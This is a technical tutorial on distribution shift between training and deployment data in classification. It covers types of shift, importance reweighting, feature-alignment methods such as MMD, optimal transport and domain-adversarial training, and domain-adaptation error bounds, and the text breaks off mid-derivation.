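# Distribution shift: why matching training and deployment data is often harder than the classification task

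## What distribution shift is and what it means to match distributions

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image or an email, one label from a fixed set. Engineers build one by collecting labeled examples and searching for a function that makes few errors on them. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) states the usual assumption that each input comes independently from one fixed but unknown distribution, and its label from a fixed conditional distribution given that input. Distribution shift occurs when this assumption fails because the classifier is trained on data from one distribution and used on data from another.

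Spam filtering is a familiar example of distribution shift. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who trains a spam filter on a work mailbox and then copies its settings to a computer at home. Personal emails differ from business emails in content, attachments and senders, so the filter may mark many of them as spam. Distributions can also shift over time. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), the book that gave the subject its other common name, describes a filter that took a few years to develop, during which the types of spam changed.

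One response to distribution shift is to make the training and deployment data look alike, before or during the classifier's training. But matching two distributions is a separate problem, and some claim it is often harder than the classification task.

### The setting

Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs and $Y$ the set of labels. A joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of meeting input $x$ together with label $y$. Training data come from the source distribution $P_S(x,y)$ and deployment data from the target distribution $P_T(x,y)$. The sets $X$ and $Y$ stay the same throughout, and shift means simply that

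$$P_S(x,y) \neq P_T(x,y).$$

In an invented example, a camera watches a yard and a classifier labels each image "person" or "no person". Of the training images, 80% show the yard by day and 20% by night. The owner then starts using the camera mostly after dark, so 20% of the new images show the yard by day and 80% by night. If the classifier errs on 2% of day images and 12% of night images, its average error is 4% on the source and 10% on the target. The error rises only because the mix of images changed, since the classifier and the meaning of "person" stayed the same.

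### Which part of the distribution changes

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The left-hand product describes how often each input occurs and which label goes with it, while the right-hand product describes how often each label occurs and what inputs with that label look like. In the standard types of shift, one factor of a product changes while the other stays fixed.

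In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). The yard camera is an example, since the share of night images does not affect whether a given image shows a person. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues report, from Amos Storkey's chapter in their book, that a change in $P(x)$ is not an issue if the model of $P(y\mid x)$ is true. Covariate shift causes problems when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, so that training favours accuracy on the common inputs, or when the training data had too few of the rare inputs to learn from.

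In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. In a medical example from *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), prevention makes an infection rarer, but patients who catch it show the same clinical picture as before. Even a classifier that was optimal in training has to change. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, construct a case in which a single measurement follows a bell curve centred on −1.5 for one class and 1.5 for the other. The classes are equally common in training, but the upper class makes up 80% of cases in deployment. With a variance of 0.5 for both curves, the best cut-off moves from 0 to about −0.23, so a reading of −0.1 should be assigned to the lower class in training and the upper class in deployment.

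In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. For example, one person reads a shop's newsletter every week, while another files the same newsletter as spam. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) links concept shift to classes whose definition depends on a frame of reference, such as "expensive" for flats in different cities.

These definitions are not fully separate. By Bayes' rule, a change in $P(y)$ with $P(x\mid y)$ fixed generally changes $P(y\mid x)$ as well, which is what moved the cut-off to −0.23. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the types by the direction of causation. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the features determine the label, as a customer's behaviour does in credit card fraud. Their term for label shift is "prior probability shift", and they use it for problems where the label produces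 the features, as in diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms. Consistent terms were needed because, among the published definitions of covariate shift they collected, some required $P(y\mid x)$ to stay fixed and one required it to change.

Real-world shifts also occur in combination. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies combinations in which the ratio of target to source probability is a function of the input times a function of the label. This family includes every sequence of covariate and label shifts. Outside such families, the prospects for adaptation are poor. Moreno-Torres and colleagues judged in 2012 that shifts in which both factors of the joint distribution change were so hard that they were currently impossible to solve. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains why this is a problem for learned features.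 If the features' distribution and the label's dependence on them may both change, and target labels are missing, the data don't determine the target joint distribution, no matter how much more of the same kind is collected.

### What the learner has from the target

How much anyone can do about a shift depends on what they hold from the target.

| Data available | Usual name | What the data reveal about the target |
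|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | Unsupervised domain adaptation | $P_T(x)$ |
| The same, plus a few target labels | Semi-supervised domain adaptation | $P_T(x)$, and a rough check on $P_T(y\mid x)$ |
| Labelled data from one or more sources, nothing from the target | Domain generalization | Nothing directly |

"Unsupervised" refers only to the target data; the source data has plenty of labels. In the yard camera example, the owner would have a week of unlabelled recordings from the new schedule. If someone labels fifty of them, the setting becomes semi-supervised. If the manufacturer must ship the classifier before the owner has chosen a schedule, the setting is domain generalization, and ordinary training on the source images is the obvious baseline.

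Most of the argument about matching concerns the unsupervised setting, where target data are easy to collect but have no labels. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) states that transferring knowledge from source to target is generally impossible without further assumptions, because the observed data may not identify an arbitrary shift. Every method in this setting therefore assumes that something stayed the same between source and target, and the unlabelled data cannot fully test that assumption.

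### What it means to match

Distribution matching covers any method that makes source and target data statistically alike before or while the classifier trains. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, even calls this the purpose of domain adaptation. Reweighting changes how much each input counts but not the input itself. In the camera example, each night image would count four times and each day image a quarter, which turns the 80:20 mix into 20:80. Feature alignment instead learns a representation $g(x)$ of the inputs that has the same distribution in source and target, often with the help of a domain classifier, a second model trained to distinguish the two. Which distributions a method can match depends on the data. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that with several labelled sources, a method can align both the features and the labels' dependence on them across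 those sources, but with one source and an unlabelled target, it can often align only the features.

Reweighting also requires support overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target must also be able to occur in the source. If the training set had contained no night images, reweighting could not have supplied them. Missing overlap also makes it harder to measure a shift, because $P_S(y\mid x)$ is undefined at inputs the source never produces. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing source inputs with target inputs through optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other with the least total movement, and comparing the label distributions within each pair.

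### Three claims in one

The statement that matching is harder than the task combines three claims, about cost, labels and harm. Any one of them can be true when the others are false. For example, a cheap match can still be misleading, and some expensive matches are worth the money.

The claim that matching takes more data or more computation than learning to classify goes back to Vapnik's advice in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (2000) to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step" when solving a problem. Vapnik was criticizing the habit of estimating the full probability density of each class and then deriving a decision rule from the densities. The densities contain more information than classification requires, and estimating them is in general an ill-posed problem, meaning that small errors in the data can produce large errors in the estimate. A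 reasonable number of observations is often enough to find a decision rule, because it contains less information than the densities.

Vapnik illustrates this with two classes that follow normal distributions in $n$ dimensions. Estimating the densities requires two mean vectors and two $n \times n$ covariance matrices, and gives a quadratic rule with $n(n+3)/2$ coefficients. A linear rule has about $n$. For a 16 by 16 pixel image, $n$ is 256, so the quadratic rule has 33,152 coefficients and the linear rule has about 256. The density method also requires inverting the estimated covariance matrices, so they have to be accurate. Vapnik adds that Fisher recommended the linear rule even for classes with different covariances, where the quadratic rule is correct.

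Vapnik compared two routes to a classifier under a single distribution, so extending his principle to "matching is harder than classifying" is an analogy that needs its own support. Advocates of matching cite the same principle. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, start from it and conclude that one should estimate the density ratio $P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, the weight used in reweighting, without estimating either density. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) also presents direct ratio estimation as an application of Vapnik's advice. The logic is sound as far as it goes, since the ratio is less general than the two densities, which determine it but cannot be recovered from it.

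Vapnik himself later complicated the picture. A density $p$ solves the equation

$$\int_{-\infty}^{x} p(t)\,dt = F(x),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution and the data supply only an approximation to it. A ratio $r$ of two densities solves

$$\int_{-\infty}^{x} r(t)\,dF_2(t) = F_1(x),$$

and now the data supply only approximations to both $F_1$ and $F_2$, so there is error on each side of the equation. Vapnik, Braga and Izmailov (2013), in *Constructive Setting of the Density Ratio Estimation Problem and its Rigorous Solution*, call this a more complicated ill-posed problem than density estimation. They also show that, for sufficiently smooth ratios, a suitable method converges to the right answer as the samples grow. So the ratio contains less information than the densities and is still awkward to compute, and neither fact says how its cost compares with that of a classifier. That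 comparison depends on the case. If the yard camera stamps each image with the time, matching takes two counts and a division, which is far easier than recognizing people. Without the time stamp, a method has to discover from the pixels that darkness is what changed.

Even a perfect match between input distributions can leave the target labels undetermined. Tasche (2023) makes this point for the related problem of estimating how common each class is in the target. Joint distributions that reproduce the observed target inputs perfectly cannot be told apart, so the problem is ill-posed without a further constraint. The same problem can arise in feature alignment. Suppose all the training images were taken by day, all the target images were taken by night, and half of each set contain a person. A representation could place night images with people on top of day images with people, and empty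 ones on top of empty ones, or it could do the reverse. The features match perfectly in both cases, but a classifier that is perfect by day makes no errors at night under the first arrangement and gets every night image wrong under the second. Reweighting under covariate shift avoids this ambiguity only because it assumes from the start that $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in the training and target data.

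Matching can make the classifier worse by enforcing agreement on things the task does not need. Some of this agreement is merely wasteful. A person detector, for example, does not need a representation in which the sky or headlight glare is equally common by day and by night. Enforced agreement becomes damaging when the two distributions ought to differ. If people appear in 50% of the original camera's day images but only 10% of its night images, they appear in 42% of source images and 18% of target images. If $g(x)$ has exactly the same distribution in both, any classifier that works from $g(x)$ must answer "person" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source will therefore answer "person" for 42% of target images, and at least 24% of its target answers will be wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) proves more generally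 that when label shares differ, driving the matching objective to zero imposes a positive lower bound on the target error, even in cases where another representation would allow a classifier with no errors on either distribution.

Differences in label shares between source and target are common. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, mentions cities with different proportions of pedestrians and warns that alignment that ignores categories can lower accuracy in such cases. Reweighting avoids this problem. Counting each night image four times and each day image as a quarter of an image lowers the weighted share of source images with people from 42% to 18%, which matches the target.

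## How matching is done: reweighting and feature alignment

### Reweighting

Suppose a classifier $h$ incurs a loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ on each example, say 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The learner wants a low average loss on the target but has labels only for the source. Under covariate shift $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in both, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_T[\ell(h(x),y)] &= \sum_{x,y} P_T(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\\
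&= \sum_{x,y} P_S(x)\,\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,P(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\\
&= E_S[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)], \qquad w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. The second line multiplies and divides by $P_S(x)$, which requires $P_S(x)>0$ wherever $P_T(x)>0$. This is the support overlap condition. The third line reads $P_S(x)P(y\mid x)$ as the source distribution, and this is where covariate shift comes in. (Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead.)

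The learner then minimizes the weighted average $\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$ over the $n$ source examples. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, trace this strategy to Shimodaira (2000). They note that the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the target loss, meaning it equals the target loss on average over repeated samples.

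In the yard camera example, the weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for day images and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for night images. With error rates of 2% by day and 12% by night, the weighted source error is

$$0.8\times0.25\times2\% + 0.2\times4\times12\% = 10\%,$$

which is exactly the target error. The weights make less difference to a model that can fit every training example, as many deep networks can, because it has no need to trade errors on some inputs for errors on others.

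### The cost in variance

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Of 1,000 source images, about 200 show the yard at night, and after reweighting those 200 carry 80% of the total weight. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} \approx \frac{n}{E_S[w(x)^2]}.$$

This is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as precise, if the losses varied equally at all inputs. For the camera, $E_S[w^2] = 0.8\times0.25^2 + 0.2\times4^2 = 3.25$, so 1,000 images count as about 308. This rule of thumb overestimates the number here because the errors are concentrated at night, where the weights are large. Calculating the variance of the weighted error rate directly shows that the 1,000 source images give an estimate only as precise as 240 labelled target images would.

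The loss can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. Let the source be a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with mean 0 and unit variance in every coordinate, and let the target be the same distribution with every mean moved to 1. For one coordinate the ratio of the two densities is $e^{x-1/2}$, and

$$E_S\left[\left(e^{x-1/2}\right)^2\right] = E_S\left[e^{2x-1}\right] = e^{2-1} = e.$$

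The coordinates are independent, so the factors multiply and $E_S[w^2]=e^d$. With $d=10$ this is about 22,000, so a million source examples have an effective sample size of about 45. Half the examples have weights below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and a small number in the far tail account for most of the total weight.

In this family, how much reweighting shrinks the effective sample depends on the distance $\delta$ between the two means, not on the number of dimensions itself, because $E_S[w^2] = e^{\delta^2}$. When every coordinate moves by 1, $\delta^2$ equals $d$. If only one of the ten coordinates had moved by 1, the exact weights would depend on that coordinate alone, and the million examples would count as about 368,000. So reweighting preserves much more of the effective sample when the shift is small or confined to a few known features, like the time stamp on the camera's images.

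Very large weights aren't always a problem either. Liu and colleagues give an example where the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density $-\log x$, so the weight goes to infinity as $x$ approaches 0. But large weights are rare enough that $E_S[w^2]=\int_0^1(\log x)^2dx=2$, so the effective sample size is still half the actual size.

### Estimating the weights

All of this assumed that $w(x)$ was known. Usually the learner has to estimate it from unlabelled inputs.

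**Domain classifier.** Pool $n$ source inputs with $m$ target inputs and train a domain classifier to output $c(x)$, the probability that $x$ came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{m\,P_T(x)}{n\,P_S(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

With equal numbers of images from the two camera schedules, a night image comes from the target with probability 0.8. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is the right weight. But the odds change quickly when $c(x)$ is close to 1. A value of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a value of 0.999 gives 999, so an error of less than one percentage point in the probability can change the weight tenfold. The domain classifier must therefore estimate probabilities accurately as well as guess the domain correctly, especially where source and target are easiest to tell apart.

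**Kernel mean matching.** This method finds the weights without a domain classifier. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features $\phi(x)$, possibly infinitely long, such that $k(x,x')$ is the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$. Kernel mean matching chooses one weight $\beta_i$ for each source input $x_i$ so that the weighted average of the source features is as close as possible to the average of the target features:

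$$\min_{\beta}\;\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i\,\phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\phi(x'_j)\right\|^2 .$$

Here $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ are the target inputs. Expanding the square leaves only kernel values, so $\phi$ need not be written out. This gives a quadratic problem in $n$ unknowns, usually with constraints that keep the weights non-negative and below a maximum. *Stable Distribution Alignment Using the Dual of the Adversarial Distance* (Usman, Saenko and Kulis, 2017) describes how Huang and colleagues used such weights in a classifier's loss in 2007. If $\phi(x)$ recorded only whether an image shows day or night, the weights would average 0.25 for day images and 4 for night images. A richer $\phi$ would also make the weights match the shares of rain or snow, whether or not these affect the detection of people.

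**Relative density ratio.** Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, were concerned that the speed at which estimates of the plain ratio converge depends on the ratio's largest value, which can be infinite even for two normal distributions. They replace the source in the denominator with a mixture of source and target:

$$r_\alpha(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{\alpha P_T(x)+(1-\alpha)P_S(x)}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

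This ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$. To estimate it, they use a model $\hat r(x)$ that is a weighted sum of bell-shaped kernels centred on the target inputs, and they minimize its expected squared distance from $r_\alpha$. Up to a constant, this distance equals

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}E_T[\hat r(x)^2]+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}E_S[\hat r(x)^2]-E_T[\hat r(x)].$$

The unknown ratio no longer appears, and sample averages can replace the three expectations. With a penalty on large coefficients, solving one system of linear equations gives the best coefficients.

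The bound introduces a bias. With $\alpha=0.5$, the camera's day images get a weight of 0.4 and its night images 1.6. These weights turn the 80:20 mix into 50:50 instead of 20:80, and the weighted error of the classifier (after dividing by the total weight) is 7% instead of 10%. In return, 1,000 images count as 640 instead of 308. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this bias by converting the estimate back into a plain ratio,

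$$w(x)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,r_\alpha(x)}{1-\alpha\,r_\alpha(x)},$$

which turns 1.6 back into 4. They first truncate the estimate so that no weight exceeds a chosen ceiling, and they raise this ceiling as the sample grows. The conversion restores the variance of the original weights below the ceiling, so what the method gains is a stable way to estimate them.

### The objective in feature alignment

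In feature alignment, a feature extractor $g$ turns each input into a list of numbers, and a label predictor $h$ works from those numbers. Training typically minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(h(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\,D\big(P_S^g,P_T^g\big),$$

where $P_S^g$ and $P_T^g$ are the distributions of the features in source and target, $D$ is a distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts relative to the source error. Without the source error, $g$ could map every image to the same point, which would match the distributions perfectly and be useless.

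The methods differ mainly in their choice of $D$, and each choice ignores some differences. For example, suppose a single feature equals −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each in the source. In the target, it equals 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. The two distributions have no value in common, but both have mean 0 and variance 1.

### Matching covariances and kernel means

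CORAL (short for correlation alignment) is the simplest of these methods. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, keep the features fixed, rescale each to mean 0 and unit variance, and then match their covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$, which record how the features vary together. They look for a linear map $A$ that minimizes

$$\left\|A^\top C_S A-C_T\right\|_F^2,$$

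the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. When both matrices are invertible, $A=C_S^{-1/2}C_T^{1/2}$ reduces this to zero. Multiplying the source features by $C_S^{-1/2}$ removes their correlations ("whitening"), and multiplying by $C_T^{1/2}$ then gives them the correlations of the target ("re-colouring"). In practice, Sun and colleagues add the identity matrix to both covariances to make the inversion stable, which makes the match approximate. An ordinary classifier then trains on the transformed source features with their original labels.

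The transformation takes four lines of code. With 795 source examples, 2,817 target examples and 4,096 features, it ran in less than a minute on a laptop. But CORAL does not correct differences that leave means and covariances unchanged, so in the test case the CORAL distance is zero and the transformation leaves the data unchanged.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect much more. It is the distance that kernel mean matching minimizes, but the learner now changes the features instead of the weights. If $s$ and $s'$ are independent draws from the source features, and $t$ and $t'$ from the target features, then

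$$\text{MMD}^2=\left\|E[\phi(s)]-E[\phi(t)]\right\|^2=E[k(s,s')]+E[k(t,t')]-2E[k(s,t)].$$

MMD is large when examples resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble examples from the other one. The differences it misses depend on the kernel. If the kernel is the dot product of the features, MMD compares only means. Sun and colleagues point out that minimizing MMD with a degree-2 polynomial kernel is similar to CORAL. With a characteristic kernel, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

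In practice, that guarantee is of little use when the kernel is much wider than the differences between the distributions. In the test case, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives a squared MMD of about 0.15, while one of width 10 gives about 0.00000002. Both values are positive, as the theory requires, but random variation between samples would completely hide the second.

In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) address this by combining kernels. They start from AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, trained on a large collection of photographs. They freeze the first three layers, fine-tune the next two, and add an MMD penalty at each of the last three, where features are most specific to the original data. Calculating MMD directly requires comparing all pairs of examples, so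 the computing time grows with the square of their number. Long and colleagues instead average over groups of two source and two target examples, which makes the time proportional to the number of examples.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move the source distribution onto the target. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the source examples and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ the target examples. A transport plan $\gamma$ states how much weight $\gamma_{ij}$ moves from $s_i$ to $t_j$, and the best plan solves

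$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\;\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\|s_i-t_j\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\gamma_{ij}=\frac1n,\;\; \sum_i\gamma_{ij}=\frac1m .$$

The constraints require each source example to send out all of its weight and each target example to receive its full share. In the test case, every unit of weight moves a distance of 1, so the minimum cost is 1. The square root of this cost is called a Wasserstein distance. The cost is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it still reflects how far apart they are when they don't overlap.

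Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, turn the plan into an adaptation method. They move each source example to the weighted average of the target examples that receive its weight,

$$\hat s_i=n\sum_j\gamma_{ij}\,t_j,$$

and train a classifier on the moved examples with their original labels. To find the plan quickly, they add a term that rewards spreading each example's weight over many destinations. The averaging then pulls points inward. In the test case, a source point at −1 that sends a quarter of its weight to −2 and the rest to 0 lands at −0.5, where the target has no points. If the spreading term dominates, every source example lands on the centre of the target. The map also exists only for the source examples at hand. *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes later methods that fit a linear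 map, a kernel map or a neural network so that new source examples can be moved too.

Optimal transport maps the source onto the target by moving the data as little as possible, on the assumption that this mapping is the correct one. Courty and colleagues prove that it is when the target is the source multiplied by a symmetric positive definite matrix and then shifted. The proof doesn't cover a target in which two equally common classes, one at −1 and the other at 1, have swapped places. Optimal transport then moves nothing because, like any other method that matches unlabelled distributions, it doesn't use the classes.

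Source labels can guide the transport plan. Courty and colleagues add a penalty when one target example receives weight from source examples of different classes. This works properly only if each class makes up the same share of the source and target data, although they report that small deviations do no harm in practice. In *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (2017), Courty, Habrard and colleagues transport features and labels together. The target has no labels, so they use the classifier's predictions instead and optimize the plan and the classifier at the same time.

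### Domain-adversarial training

The distances so far come from a fixed formula. Domain-adversarial training instead learns its distance during training, with a domain classifier. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, start from a discrepancy known as the $\mathcal H$-divergence. For a class $\mathcal H$ of functions $\eta$ that answer 0 or 1, it is

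$$d_{\mathcal H}=2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal H}\left|\Pr_S[\eta(x)=1]-\Pr_T[\eta(x)=1]\right|.$$

The discrepancy is hard to compute exactly, so researchers often approximate it by training a domain classifier, measuring its error $\varepsilon$ and calculating $2(1-2\varepsilon)$. In the camera example, the rule "night means target" is wrong for 20% of the images in each domain, so the discrepancy is 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2.

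A domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, consists of the feature extractor $g$, the label predictor $h$ and a domain classifier $c$ that works from the features. It solves

$$\min_{g,h}\;\max_{c}\;\; L_y(g,h)-\lambda\,L_d(g,c),$$

where $L_y$ is the average label loss on the source and $L_d$ is the domain classifier's average loss on the source plus its average loss on the target. Each training step goes as follows:

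1. The extractor computes features for some source and target examples.
2. The label predictor classifies the source examples, and the domain classifier guesses the origin of all of them.
3. The label predictor changes its parameters to lower the label loss, and the domain classifier changes its parameters to lower the domain loss.
4. The extractor changes its parameters to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

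Standard software only lowers losses, so for step 4 Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient of the domain loss by −1 during backpropagation. In the first version, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the factor was $-\lambda$. With this layer in place, ordinary gradient descent on the whole network carries out all the steps at once.

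DANN ignores any difference that its domain classifier doesn't detect. In the test case, the feature exceeds 0.5 in half of the source but only an eighth of the target, so a threshold at 0.5 detects the shift, and the $\mathcal H$-divergence for threshold rules is 0.75. But the smallest version of DANN uses logistic regression as its domain classifier, and when two equally large groups have the same mean, the best logistic regression outputs 1/2 for every input. The learned distance is then zero, even though a rule of the same linear form could distinguish the groups. A deeper domain classifier can detect such differences. Ganin and colleagues recommend choosing the domain classifier from a class at least as rich as the label predictor's, to preserve the guarantee behind the method.

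### Why adversarial training is unstable

DANN measures the distance between the two sets of features by training the domain classifier to find the largest difference between them, while training the extractor to make that difference small. This is a minimax problem, and gradient descent is much less reliable for such problems than for plain minimization.

Usman and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(u,v)=uv$, where one player picks $u$ to minimize $f$ and the other picks $v$ to maximize it. The only solution is $(0,0)$. With learning rate $\mu$, simultaneous gradient steps are

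$$u\leftarrow u-\mu v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\mu u,$$

and each step multiplies $u^2+v^2$ by $1+\mu^2$. The point circles the solution and slowly drifts away from it. With $\mu=0.1$, it is 64% farther away after 100 steps. Something similar can happen in DANN. When the extractor removes the difference that the domain classifier relies on, the domain classifier can switch to another difference, and removing that one may bring the first one back.

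Adding some curvature lets the steps converge, but only if they are small. If $f(u,v)=uv+\frac a2u^2-\frac a2v^2$ with $a>0$, they converge only when the learning rate $\mu$ is below $2a/(1+a^2)$. For $a=0.1$ the limit is about 0.2, whereas plain minimization of $\frac a2u^2$ converges for any learning rate below 20. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for the full method in *Domain Adversarial Training*. They treat the three networks as players in a game and look for a local Nash equilibrium, a point where no network can lower its own cost by a small change to its own parameters. Gradient descent with the reversal layer may not be guaranteed to converge to such a point unless the learning rate stays below a bound. They replace gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the gradient at several trial points before each step and don't need this bound.

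Training can also stall when the domain classifier is too accurate. If it assigns a source example a probability $c$ of coming from the target, the gradient of the domain loss with respect to the classifier's raw score is $c$. When $c$ is 0.001, the extractor receives almost no gradient, even though the source and target features are still far apart. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, identifies this vanishing gradient as a weakness of the minimax objective. Ganin and colleagues suggest training the extractor with a different loss whose gradient stays large, a fix borrowed from generative adversarial networks, which have the same problem.

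*Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) changes the distance instead. In place of a domain classifier it uses a critic, a function $f$ that assigns each feature vector a score and whose slope may not exceed 1. The largest possible gap between the average source score and the average target score is a Wasserstein distance:

$$W_1=\max_{f}\;E_S[f(g(x))]-E_T[f(g(x))].$$

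A penalty on the critic's gradient enforces the limit on its slope. The critic's scores don't level off as a classifier's probabilities do, so the method can train the critic to its optimum before each update of the extractor, although the problem is still minimax.

Usman and colleagues replace the maximization with its dual when the domain classifier is linear or linear in the features of a kernel. The dual is an equivalent minimization over weights on the individual examples, so both parts of the problem become minimizations and gradient descent converges with a suitable learning rate. When all the weights are equal, the new objective is MMD plus a constant. The method gains stability but can't use the deep domain classifiers that adversarial training normally allows.

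## Theory of error: when matched distributions give accurate predictions

In the yard camera example, a classifier could make no errors on the source, use features with identical distributions in both domains, and still fail on the target. Most of the theory about when this happens starts from a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007 and extended in 2010.

### The bound behind feature alignment

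Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target, and let $\mathcal H$ be the class of classifiers the learner can choose from. The bound uses a discrepancy that compares how often two classifiers disagree in each distribution:

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\left|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\right|.$$

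It also uses the classifier $h^*$ in $\mathcal H$ with the smallest sum of source and target error. This sum, $\lambda^*=\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, is the joint optimal error. For every $h$ in $\mathcal H$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda^*.$$

To prove this, write $\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$ for the share of target inputs on which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree, and $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)$ for the same share in the source. Then

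$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T(h)&\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)\\
&\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}\\
&\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because wherever $h$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. The second holds because the discrepancy limits how much their disagreement can change between source and target. The third holds because at least one of two disagreeing classifiers is wrong. The first two terms of the last line add up to $\lambda^*$.

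The bound can be very loose. The yard camera's classifier misclassifies 4% of source images. If $\mathcal H$ includes two classifiers that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image, they disagree on 20% of the source and 80% of the target, so half the discrepancy is 0.6. Even if another classifier in $\mathcal H$ is perfect on both distributions, which makes $\lambda^*$ zero, the bound only limits the target error to 64%, while the actual target error is 10%.

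Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, call this bound the foundation of many recent feature-alignment methods. These methods apply it to classifiers that work from the features $g(x)$. Training reduces the source error, which can be measured with source labels, and the discrepancy, which can be measured with unlabelled data. But measuring $\lambda^*$ requires target labels, so these methods can only assume that it stays small.

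Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that choosing a representation $g$ can't reduce the best joint error, $\lambda^*$. Fixing $g$ leaves the learner fewer classifiers to choose from, so $\lambda^*$ can only rise or stay the same, and the largest possible disagreement can only fall or stay the same.

### A perfect match with the labels reversed

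Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which $\lambda^*$ rises to its maximum. The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. On these raw inputs, the rule "answer 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors on either distribution.

Now let $g$ add 1 to every negative input and subtract 1 from every positive one. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so the match is perfect. But a source feature has label 1 when it is above 1/2, and a target feature has label 1 when it is below 1/2. The feature 0.7, for example, comes from the source input −0.3, which has label 1, and from the target input 1.7, which has label 0. Whatever a classifier answers at 0.7 is right in one distribution and wrong in the other. The same is true at every other feature, so

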